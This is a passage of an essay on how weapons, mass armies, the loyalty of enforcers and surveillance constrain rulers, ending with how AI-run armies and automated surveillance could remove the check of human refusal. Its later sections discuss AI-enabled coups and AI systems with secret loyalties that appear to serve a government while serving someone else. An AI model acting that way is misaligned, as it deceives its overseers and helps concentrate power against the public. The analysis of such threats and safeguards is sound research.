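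The Incas don't fit this pattern well, because they built an enormous empire without horses or iron. Turchin and colleagues point to the llama, the only sizeable transport animal in the Americas. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, supports this kind of research and wishes historians would engage with it, but he says that llamas do little to explain such an empire and that the 2022 paper "papered over" the problem.

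### Gunpowder under kings and revolutionaries

Orwell treated the connection between gunpowder and the fall of feudalism as well known. When feudalism declined, kings were the first to benefit. Europeans had guns by the 1320s, and guns served monarchs for most of the time from then until the French Revolution began in 1789.

A siege train of cannon was expensive, but it could take in days a castle that might once have held out for months. Charles VII of France used artillery to retake Normandy in 1449 and 1450, and Ottoman guns helped breach the walls of Constantinople in 1453. Engineers responded with low, thick bastions that could absorb cannon fire. These restored the defence, but few barons could afford them, so the new fortresses mainly protected states rather than the nobles whose castles had become vulnerable.

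Handguns are harder to reconcile with Orwell's argument, since they were fairly cheap and easy to learn to use. In Japan, where Portuguese traders introduced matchlocks in 1543, warlords soon equipped thousands of foot soldiers with them. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who won the civil wars, ordered the peasants to hand over their weapons in 1588. Once disarmed, they could not benefit from guns being cheap, and the shoguns who followed Hideyoshi ruled for two and a half centuries.

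Swiss peasants and townsmen had used pikes and halberds, not guns, to beat knights. Their cantons governed themselves, so the Swiss are a good example for Orwell's argument. But mountains also protected them, and many Swiss pikemen later hired themselves out to foreign kings.

In *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), the political scientist Brian Downing argued that European states developed different political systems because of how they paid for their soldiers, since all of them had muskets. Medieval Europe had many assemblies and local rights. Rulers who had to raise a large modern army from their own population, as in Prussia and France, crushed these institutions. The institutions survived in England, which had the sea around it and needed a smaller army, in the Dutch Republic, which had trade, and in Sweden, which could live partly off conquered land.

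Orwell meant a narrower period, between the inventions of the flintlock and the percussion cap, roughly from the early seventeenth century to the early nineteenth. He thought the musket was then good enough to win battles and simple enough to make almost anywhere, and that this made the American and French revolutions possible. Catherine the Great's troops also used muskets when they put down a huge rising of Cossacks and peasants in the 1770s.

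Revolutionaries also could not count on making their own weapons and gunpowder. The historian Orlando Stephenson calculated in 1925 that about nine tenths of the gunpowder available to the Americans in the first two and a half years of the Revolutionary War was imported or made from imported saltpetre. On 14 July 1789 a Paris crowd took tens of thousands of muskets from a royal store at the Invalides, then went to the Bastille for gunpowder because they had almost none.

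Muskets probably made popular revolts more dangerous, but they were far from sufficient. Democracy also has advantages that don't depend on the type of gun. People may accept higher taxes from a government they regard as their own, and a faction strong enough to win a civil war can often win an election instead. Citizen armies also mattered, because governments needed so many willing men.

### Rifles and machine guns in the colonies

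Orwell pointed out that breech-loading rifles gave colonised peoples a better chance of resisting. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia imported large numbers of them, some from Italy itself, and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. But two years later, a British and Egyptian force fought the army of the Mahdist state at Omdurman in Sudan. It killed more than 10,000 men with Maxim machine guns, artillery and modern rifles, and lost 48.

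A machine gun was not very expensive for a government. The British had the advantage because they had factories to make the guns and ammunition and a railway to carry them across the desert, while their enemy could get neither. Colonial powers also tried to preserve this advantage by agreeing, in the Brussels Act of 1890, to restrict imports of modern firearms into most of tropical Africa. When European armies used machine guns against each other in 1914, the weapon produced a long stalemate.

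Ethiopia provides a second test, with most other conditions unchanged. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, against which the Ethiopians had almost no defence, and took the capital within eight months. This supports Orwell's view that later weapons favoured industrial states. But the weapons were less useful for governing the country than for conquering it. Ethiopian guerrillas went on fighting, and Italy never fully controlled the countryside before British, Ethiopian and other troops drove it out in 1941.

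### Dynamite, Kalashnikovs and encrypted money

Orwell wrote that only a weapon independent of huge factories could reverse the drift of power towards the state. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin thinks several such weapons have appeared. In *Power to the People* (2020), she distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which governments can keep to themselves, from open ones that anyone can buy and adapt. Open technologies produce what she calls "lethal empowerment". The dangerous ones tend to be cheap, simple, portable, easy to hide and useful for several purposes, and often aren't the newest.

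One of Cronin's main cases is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction. Anarchists and revolutionaries used it in 52 countries between 1867 and 1934, and attacks rose as its price fell. Another is the Kalashnikov rifle, which the Soviet Union first kept secret and then handed out to allies and rebels around the world. She links its spread to the greater success of insurgents after 1945.

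Revolutionaries killed officials with dynamite but hardly ever changed who ruled. After they assassinated Tsar Alexander II with bombs in 1881, his son governed more harshly. Rebels armed with Kalashnikovs did win wars, but the rifle doesn't explain why states first became much worse at defeating rebels. The political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that this decline came after the First World War, decades before the Kalashnikov existed. They blamed mechanisation, arguing that nineteenth-century soldiers who lived off the land had to deal with villagers and so learned who the rebels were, whereas soldiers in vehicles with long supply lines learned much less. If they are right, some of the weapons Orwell called tyrannical made armies worse at holding down a population.

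Rebel victories also don't necessarily bring freedom. Vietnam's communists won with Kalashnikovs and set up a one-party state. The political scientist Deborah Avant has criticised Cronin for assuming that states keep order while other groups cause disorder, when technology can also help a malevolent state. This is a serious omission when the question is liberty. The spread of coercive power beyond a government may lead to freedom, rule by a warlord, or another government.

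*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former *Times* editor William Rees-Mogg, goes much further than Cronin. They argued that the form of government depends on how much people can gain by violence. Gunpowder and industry had made large-scale violence more rewarding and so produced nation states, which is almost the reverse of Orwell's view of the musket. They expected computers to make it less rewarding, because encryption makes wealth easy to hide and hard to seize. The rich would shop around for governments, and the nation state would wither.

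Taxes have not fallen so far in the rich countries of the OECD. They averaged about 33 per cent of national income in 2000 and about 34 per cent in 2023. Davidson and Rees-Mogg foresaw private digital money surprisingly well, but they mistook protection of money for protection from force. Encryption can protect a password, but investigators can still arrest its owner, search the owner's home and question any accomplices. In 2022 American investigators recovered about 3.6 billion dollars in stolen bitcoin after finding the keys in a suspect's online storage.

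### Drones in Ukraine and Myanmar

The small attack drone looks like the kind of weapon Orwell hoped for. In Ukraine, pilots wearing video goggles steer explosive "first-person-view" drones into trenches, trucks and tanks. Each drone costs about 500 dollars, while a modern tank costs several million. Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the *New York Times* in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. He was not a neutral source, and nobody has an independent count. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones.

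They also reported that 60 to 80 per cent of these drones failed to reach their targets because of jamming, bad weather, faults or nets. A hit therefore takes 2.5 to 5 drones on average, which cost about 1,250 to 2,500 dollars in total. Destroying a tank often takes more than one hit, but is still very cheap.

Fighting a whole war with cheap drones is expensive. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025 for about 2.6 billion dollars. Ukraine also needed trained pilots, constant redesign, artillery to pin the enemy down and many parts from China, and both sides still rely on infantry to hold ground. The drones have helped a smaller state resist a larger one, but that smaller state has tens of millions of people and rich allies. Russia has also copied Ukraine's methods and improved on some of them, for example by steering drones through long optical fibres,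 which can't be jammed.

Myanmar is a better test of what drones do for people fighting their own government. The army seized power in February 2021. Its opponents had few heavy weapons, so they fixed home-made bombs to hobby quadcopters and crop-spraying drones. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies began a large offensive near the Chinese border and dropped bombs from drones on one outpost after another. The army was slow to respond. In August 2024 it lost the town of Lashio and, for the first time, a regional command headquarters.

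By then the army was buying large numbers of drones and jammers, many from China, and using the drones to find targets for its artillery and jets. During 2025 it retook several towns on the road to Lashio. The rebels' early advantage had lasted two or three years. Drones were only one reason for the army's recovery. It had begun to conscript young men in 2024, and China, which wanted a quiet border, pressed the rebels to stop fighting, restricted their supplies and got Lashio handed back in April 2025. Much as with the colonial rifle, a cheap weapon helped rebels less when a foreign power could cut off the supply.

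The Islamist rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used home-made drones in the offensive that overthrew Syria's Bashar al-Assad in under two weeks in late 2024. But Assad's army was demoralised, his foreign protectors were busy elsewhere, and most of his soldiers resisted little.

Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in a 2022 article, "Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War", that drones did not put weak actors on equal terms with strong ones. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and worked best with support from other forces. The war in Ukraine has since shown that they underestimated small drones used in large numbers. Their finding about support has held up better, and it implies an advantage for organisations that can afford several kinds of forces, which are usually states.

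Greater autonomy could shift the balance again. A drone that can find its own target needs neither a skilled pilot nor a radio link that can be jammed. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) note that a handful of countries have dominated the necessary expertise, data and chip-making. This resembles Orwell's example of the battleship, a costly weapon that favors powerful states. Yet they think worldwide spread is inevitable and call restrictions on hardware and software futile. They describe a Russian attack drone, the Lancet, that tracked targets with a computing module from the American company Nvidia.

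Whether a weapon is cheap also depends on the buyer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a price of two to five million dollars for the Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet that can escort fighters, which is cheap for an air force but far more than most rebels can afford. They expect weaker opponents of automated armies to turn to terrorism and assassination, because they will no longer be able to inflict heavy losses on soldiers. The weak would still have some coercive power, but they would be using it against civilians.

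### If the rifleman no longer decides

Suppose that democracy did depend on the rifleman, because a government needed the support of many people who could fight. If guided weapons can beat riflemen, and automated factories can mass-produce them, a government's strength may no longer depend on its popularity. It could ignore large protests and kill individual dissenters cheaply. Hackers and saboteurs might still do damage, but a few skilled people who can disrupt a government constrain it much less than a population whose consent it needs.

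However, a government's survival depends on controlling territory, and recent wars give little reason to think that better weapons make occupation easy. The United States defeated the armies of Iraq and Afghanistan in weeks, then spent years failing to secure either country. Air power can destroy a government's missile sites and factories without changing who polices the streets. A popular uprising can force a government to occupy its own cities, and the rebels choose where to challenge its control. On this view, legitimacy still matters a great deal, because a hostile population can make a country ungovernable.

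That argument is convincing for a ruler who wants a working economy, but weaker for one who wants only mines, oil wells and factory sites, and has machines to work them. People living nearby could still cut pipelines and blow up roads, and the ruler might find it cheaper to share the proceeds than to keep fighting them. Something like this happened in the Niger Delta, where from 2006 militants with rifles and speedboats cut Nigeria's oil output by around a quarter. In 2009 the government offered them an amnesty and monthly payments.

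But the bargain depended on the militants being able to reach the pipelines and on the government being unwilling to kill or expel everyone in the delta. New weapons might change both. A fleet of cheap armed drones might stop saboteurs from getting near a pipeline, and it would not make a government more reluctant to clear out the villages.

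## How many willing people force requires

A ruler who decides to clear a village needs people who will do it. If he threatens to shoot soldiers who refuse, he needs other soldiers to do the shooting. Some people must therefore obey for a reason other than the ruler's own strength, because he is only one man.

### La Boétie and Hume

Étienne de La Boétie, a Frenchman, was in his teens when he wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (1548). He asked why a million people would obey a single tyrant, often a cowardly one, who has only two eyes and two hands. He answered that the tyrant's victims supply the rest by spying and fighting for him, so they can bring him down without attacking him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed", he wrote, comparing the tyrant to a huge statue that falls when its pedestal is removed.

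Later in the essay he gave a less hopeful account. Five or six men advise the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and under the six hundred are six thousand more, who govern provinces or handle money. If this is right, a ploughman who resolves to serve no more achieves very little, because a tax collector and a few soldiers can deal with him. The six thousand are the ones whose refusal would matter, but they benefit from the tyranny.

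But a tyrant's guards and favourites are also dangerous to him. La Boétie thought that guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved. Favourites often killed their tyrant too, because they had seen what he did to other people and couldn't trust him to spare them.

Two centuries later, the philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), found it surprising that a few people govern so many so easily, when "Force is always on the side of the governed". He concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them, such as the belief that a government is useful or that it has a right to rule. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

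A ruler who needs willing enforcers has to satisfy them, but whether anyone else benefits depends on what the enforcers want and whom they care about. Enforcers have overthrown rulers without doing much for the peasants. The mamluks murdered their sultan in 1250 and then ruled Egypt themselves for more than two and a half centuries. In Rome, the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax in 193 and auctioned the throne.

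Hume also saw that fear can't fully explain obedience. One man can subdue only a few people by his own strength, so people who fear a tyrant must presume that others will obey him. A soldier may hate the ruler and still obey because he expects the soldier next to him to obey, and that soldier may be thinking the same.

### A ruler with a hundred commanders

An officer who refuses an order alone may be executed, but if most officers refuse, the ruler falls and those who obeyed may be put on trial. Each officer therefore wants to do what the others do. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (Dragu and Lupu, 2018) models this problem mathematically. In the model, repression can become a coordination problem once opposition to the regime is strong enough, and leaders who expect their agents to disobey are less likely to order it. This restraint has the most potential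 in regimes that are partly democratic and partly authoritarian, presumably because officers there are less sure what their colleagues will do.

Suppose that a ruler wants to crush a protest movement and needs at least 60 of his 100 unit commanders to obey. If each commander decides independently and obeys with probability p, the ruler's chance of success is

P = Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 60 to k = 100

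where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k commanders out of 100. If p is 0.5, he succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If p is 0.6 his chance is 54 per cent, and if p is 0.7 it is about 99 per cent. The ruler doesn't need to be loved, then. A modest increase in the average commander's willingness turns almost certain failure into almost certain success.

Now suppose that the commanders consider who will win, and that the punishment for refusing if the ruler survives is three times as bad as the punishment for obeying if he falls. If q is the chance that he survives, the expected punishment is 3q for refusing and 1 − q for obeying, so a commander should obey whenever q is above 25 per cent. If the commanders all believe that each colleague has a 50 per cent chance of obeying, they put the ruler's chance of survival at 3 per cent and refuse. If they all believe that each colleague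 has a 70 per cent chance of obeying, they put it at 99 per cent and obey. In both cases, their decisions help bring about the outcome they expected.

Rulers therefore have a strong reason to look secure, even when they aren't. In another formal model, *Repressive agent defections* (2019), a leader may order repression partly to hide how likely he is to lose power, which discourages his agents from deserting.

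Refusals can also spread from one commander to another. Suppose a ruler has 100 commanders. Ten will refuse whatever happens, and fifty will always obey. The other forty fall into four groups of ten, which will refuse once they see 10, 20, 30 and 40 refusals respectively. The first ten refusals set off the next ten, and so on until fifty commanders have refused and the ruler fails. But if he bribes five of the group that would refuse at 10 refusals, so that they wait for 20, the process stops at 15. He then has 85 obedient commanders instead of 50, although hardly anyone's opinion of him has changed.

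Mutinies are very hard to predict. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against the student protesters. The government imprisoned him, other commanders went ahead, and soldiers killed hundreds of people. In Moscow two years later, the leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

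If machines that always obey replace some of the commanders, the ruler needs fewer people. Each remaining human stays at 0.5 in the table.

| Units that machines command | Human commanders he needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 50 of 90 | 17% |
| 20 | 40 of 80 | 54% |
| 30 | 30 of 70 | 91% |
| 40 | 20 of 60 | more than 99% |

He doesn't have to automate most of the army. With 20 machine units, his chance is already well above 25 per cent, so commanders who only want to be on the winning side would start to obey too.

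### What armies have done in a crisis

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) identifies 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demanded that a dictator step down, the police failed to contain it, and he needed the army to stay in power.

| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
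| Used large-scale violence | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused or changed sides | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one case unknown) |

Armies obeyed in almost half the cases, so neither dictators nor protesters can be sure what soldiers will do. More surprisingly, 12 of the 19 rulers whose armies did use violence still fell. A ruler's inner circle, La Boétie's five or six favourites, can be as dangerous to him as the army. In Poland in 1970, troops and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, but Władysław Gomułka's colleagues in the Politburo then pushed him out.

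Croissant and colleagues also cite a count of all autocratic leaders who lost power between 1950 and 2012. Only 7 per cent fell to nonviolent mass protest, while a third fell to coups by soldiers or other insiders. The 40 cases probably overstate how often armies refuse, since people who are sure the army will shoot may never join a mass protest.

Refusal usually led to democracy and coups seldom did, which bears out the warning about the mamluks. Egypt's army removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and the elected president Mohamed Morsi in 2013, and its commander, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, then became president.

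Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. When security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, full success became more than four times as likely, relative to failure. A review of their later book in E-International Relations reports that such defections raised the probability of success by 60 per cent.

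Stephan and Chenoweth expected soldiers to desert more readily when the crowd was unarmed, but they found that nonviolence had no statistically significant effect on defections. Defections occurred in 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones. So almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large-scale mutiny. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians may have changed sides instead, as many did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

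These figures probably exaggerate how much defections cause success. If officers want to be on the winning side, they will defect to campaigns that are about to succeed anyway. Stephan and Chenoweth also acknowledge that their list leaves out movements that governments crushed as soon as they began, which makes nonviolence look more effective than it is.

Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) found that they succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time since 2010, when violent campaigns succeeded only 8 per cent of the time. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 per cent of movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010.

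One explanation is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements, provoke them into violence and imprison their leaders. According to a summary of research on "smart" repression (Waging Nonviolence, 2017), governments have also become better at keeping their security forces loyal. Bahrain's monarchy, for example, had filled its forces with Sunni Muslims, many of them foreigners, who had little in common with the mainly Shia protesters in 2011.

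Chenoweth puts more of the blame on the movements. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it involved only 1.3 per cent. Recent movements have relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes, which do more economic damage. Social media makes it easier to gather a crowd, but it also makes it easier for the police to identify people in it, and a crowd that gathered overnight may have nobody who can negotiate or plan. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, compared with about a third of earlier ones, and soldiers are more willing to fire on people who attack them.

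These explanations are hard to separate, because better repression could itself be keeping crowds small. They also work in the same direction, since a commander who sees a small, leaderless crowd has less reason to think that his colleagues will refuse orders. In any case, success rates fell before any government had replaced its soldiers with machines, so rulers can weaken this check a good deal by choosing and rewarding the right people.

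### Mass armies and the vote

Besides enforcers at home, a ruler may need soldiers to fight foreign enemies, and in some periods he has needed a great many. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski called the share of a population that serves in war the "military participation ratio" and argued that societies become more equal when it rises. A government that needs nearly every man to fight has to offer those men something in return, and men with weapons and training are harder to ignore. When a few specialists do the fighting, as medieval knights did, they can keep the rewards for themselves.

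*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012; final version 2014) gives figures for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. In years of war, these countries had on average 1.8 per cent of their population under arms in the seventeenth century, 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth and 1.7 per cent in the nineteenth. The average doubled to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth century, and the share sometimes passed 10 per cent during the world wars.

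Onorato and colleagues found that the share of the population in the army rose by about two percentage points after 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways. They found no general increase after 1789, although historians have often credited the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. Before railways could supply them, armies had to carry their food by wagon or take it from the countryside, and a million men in one place would soon have starved. Most of the great powers then stopped letting richer men buy their way out of service. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1868 in Austria, 1874 in Russia, 1907 in Italy and 1916 in Britain.

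After 1970, mobilisation fell by about as much as it had risen. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to guided missiles and other precise weapons, which let a country destroy distant targets without sending a large army. They are more cautious about the fall than the rise, because there have been few great-power wars since 1970 and the countries that acquired cruise missiles may have differed in other ways.

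Rulers who needed mass armies seem to have made some concessions to their people. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites who needed conscripts began to provide public services and took less for themselves (working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* that democracy spread when rulers had to bargain for soldiers. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave the vote to nearly all men in 1909. In 1918, after two years of conscription, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over thirty.

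Conscription has also existed for long periods without equal voting rights. Prussia made conscription universal in 1813, but from 1849 until 1918 it weighted men's votes by how much tax they paid. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South couldn't vote until 1965. Governments can also make people willing to fight without giving them any power. One method Alesina and colleagues describe is nation-building, meaning policies that make a population more alike and more attached to the state. These policies presumably require a ruler to give up less power than elections do.

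The most encouraging evidence for anyone worried about automation is that the number of democracies rose sharply in the three decades after 1970, even as mass armies shrank. If democracy had depended on those armies, it should have retreated. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. People who already have political rights can evidently defend them by other means. But all of the smaller armies still consisted of people who could refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would change that.

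### Forces that need few people

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that even dictators now depend on a coalition of supporters who can desert them. If AI systems that obeyed the dictator could run the army, the police and the civil service, he would no longer need that coalition. They also worry about the long run, because human supporters change their minds, retire and die, whereas a regime could copy the goals of its AI systems unchanged indefinitely. Unlike La Boétie's tyrant, such a regime would not have to keep buying loyalty once it had obtained it.

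*The Logic of Political Survival*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, helps to explain why it matters how many supporters a ruler needs. Suppose a ruler has a billion dollars to spend on the people who keep him in power. If there are a thousand of them, he can give each a million dollars. If there are ten million, each would get only a hundred dollars, and he would do better to spend the money on roads and hospitals they can all use. If machines replaced most of his supporters, he would have more reason to return to private gifts.

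Democracies would be at risk too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try. Ordinary coups need many people to cooperate or at least stand aside. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve a government but serves somebody else. Hume's sultan knew that he had to keep his mamluks happy, but a government might get no warning that its automated army was secretly disloyal.

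One reply is that machines need people too. By the US Air Force's count in 2011, it took about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. People still mine the metal, make the chips, repair the engines and write the software, and any of them could refuse.

How easily a ruler can replace the people he needs matters more than how many he needs. Suppose he needs all of his five engineers to cooperate, and each independently does so with probability 0.7. His chance of getting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, whereas the same willingness among a hundred commanders gave him a 99 per cent chance of success. A few indispensable people can therefore restrain a ruler better than a large army can. But he will surely see this and train more engineers. If he has ten and any five will do, his chance rises to 95 per cent.

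Support workers are also in a weaker position to refuse than soldiers. A mechanic may not know what a drone will do tomorrow, and doesn't have to look at the person it kills. A strike at a parts factory might take weeks to ground an automated force, and a coup could be over by then. Machines may also eventually do the repairs and the programming. The argument that automated forces still need willing workers is convincing for the next few years, but it gets weaker as automation improves.

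Another reply is that people can resist a ruler whose enforcers all stay loyal. In 1942 Vidkun Quisling, who governed Norway under German occupation, ordered teachers to join a fascist union. Most of the country's 12,000 teachers refused. He arrested about a thousand and sent some to forced labour in the Arctic, but within months he gave up the plan and let them go home. The German army stayed obedient throughout. The teachers won because Quisling wanted the schools open and had no other teachers.

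The most promising reply is that engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Human conscience is a less reliable safeguard than people like to think. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men they were about to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once, though others dropped out after the killing began. A machine has no career to protect or comrades to disappoint, so one designed to refuse to fire on peaceful crowds might do so more consistently than soldiers have.

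Davidson and colleagues propose several such measures. Developers would set and enforce rules against misuse and check their systems for secret loyalties, and governments would buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would restore something like the check that the hundred commanders provided. Suppose that each system has a 10 per cent chance of obeying an unlawful order. If one system runs the whole army, a would-be dictator succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If five independent systems run a fifth each, and he needs three, he succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. However, five systems would be little safer than one if all the suppliers had copied the same software, because the systems would share its faults and back doors.

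Governments may not want machines that can refuse unlawful orders, because generals will worry that a machine might refuse a lawful one in the middle of a battle. The machines also might not stop a ruler who controls the courts or the legislature, since he can make an atrocity lawful. Software is easier to change than a soldier's conscience, and a ruler who could order an update could remove the refusal from every machine overnight. The safeguard would therefore depend heavily on how many people had to approve an update and whether the ruler could dismiss them.

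## Watching a whole population

A ruler whose soldiers and machines always obey still has to know where to send them. His threats work only if he notices disobedience and can trace it to someone. If farmers hide their grain before the tax collector comes and nobody will say who did it, the ruler can punish either no one or the whole village, and neither gives a farmer much reason to hand over his grain.

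Suppose that the ruler punishes a person who disobeys with probability g, and a person who obeys with probability i, whether by mistake or in a mass reprisal. If the punishment is as bad as losing an amount F, disobeying makes a person worse off on average by

(g − i) × F

Suppose a farmer can keep grain worth 100 by hiding it, and the fine is 1,000. If the ruler catches 5 per cent of hiders and never fines an honest farmer, the average fine for hiding is 50, so hiding is worth the risk. If he catches 20 per cent, the average is 200, and hiding isn't worth it. But if he burns down half the houses in the village at random, honest farmers and hiders are equally likely to be punished, so obeying makes a farmer no safer. Better information makes a ruler more likely to punish the guilty and less likely to punish the innocent, so he can get more obedience with less violence.

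Information helps a ruler less when people disobey openly and in large numbers. Quisling could easily find out which Norwegian teachers had refused to join his union, but knowing this didn't help him.

### Surnames, maps and registers

The political scientist James C. Scott called a society "legible" when officials can identify its people and property from a distance. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how much work states put into making societies legible. In 1849, for example, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue, because officials could not keep track of who had paid tax.

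Legibility lets a state use force more precisely. In May 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map with one dot for every ten Jews. The Germans and their helpers later murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. Scott pointed out that the same information could have helped a government feed those people. He thought the worst state-made disasters also required an authoritarian government and a society too weak to resist it.

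Legibility adds to a state's infrastructural power, its power to act through society, but not necessarily to its despotic power over society. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) gives the example of the Chinese emperor, who in principle owned all of China. An emperor could order anyone's execution but had trouble reaching people he could not see. No state before about 1850 could assess and tax people's incomes at source, as modern democracies routinely do.

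Mann found that infrastructural power had grown over the long run, while despotism had come and gone in every period. Better records don't lead directly to tyranny, since today's democracies keep better records than Rome did but are less tyrannical. One reason is that states can't keep such techniques to themselves. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a tool of temple and palace accountants and at first strengthened despotic empires. But by about 1000 BC, simpler alphabets had spread to traders and village priests, whose peoples came to rival those empires.

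This may be a poor guide to facial recognition, since someone who learns to write can do most of what a scribe can, but someone who buys a camera doesn't get the police's database of faces. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* warns that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime, though it also gives firms and citizens' groups ways to contest what the state does.

### The cost of watching by hand

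Communist East Germany tried harder than almost any other state to watch its people without computers. In the 1980s its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, 2019). Together they made up about one in 75 of the population. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 4.6 million people and China about 19 million.

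Even 227,000 people were far too few to watch everybody. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes about four people working 40 hours each. If all 227,000 had done this full time, they could have followed about 54,000 people, or a third of one per cent of the population. In practice, the informers had ordinary jobs and occasionally reported on friends and colleagues.

Informers also did lasting damage. Berlin ran almost everything in East Germany, but it let the Stasi office in each district decide how to spy, so otherwise similar counties on either side of a district border could have quite different numbers of informers. Lichter and colleagues used these borders to estimate the effects of spying on East Germans who joined a household survey in 1990. In the average county, 0.38 per cent of people were operative informers, who did the actual spying. Where the share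 was 0.14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), people later trusted strangers less, by a tenth of a standard deviation, earned 84 euros a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

The effect on trust is small, and the method assumes that, apart from the Stasi, neighbouring districts differed little in ways that mattered. It also can't separate the effect of informers from that of the arrests and ruined careers that followed their reports. But the direction is plausible, since people who expect betrayal will be slow to start a business with a stranger. The economic harm seems to be only a weak check on coercion. A ruler who spies on everyone makes his country poorer, but the losses Lichter and colleagues measured came after reunification, when the men who had ordered the spying were out of power.

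The surveillance did not save the regime either. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had informers throughout the opposition, but the police and soldiers in the city let the crowd pass.

### What software changes

The Stasi left about 111 kilometres of files, and people had to read whatever went into them. Listening to a million hours of recorded telephone calls would take 500 people a year, at 2,000 hours each. If software can transcribe and search an hour of speech for ten cents, the same job costs 100,000 dollars. Camera surveillance has also been limited by how much people can watch. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports that China had 350 million cameras by 2018, one for every 4.1 people, and no police force could watch that many screens.

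*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether automated watching works. It matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China with local police contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

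Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest by studying weather that makes protests more likely. Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition would not show whether it worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. In places with one standard deviation more facial recognition, this weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the weather had about half as much effect. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that police had lacked software to interpret the pictures. Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

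This evidence is good but not conclusive. The reduction of a quarter falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in two of the four versions of the analysis. The counts of unrest come from news reports, and police with better technology may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely, because Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect on unrest, which makes the finding more credible. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

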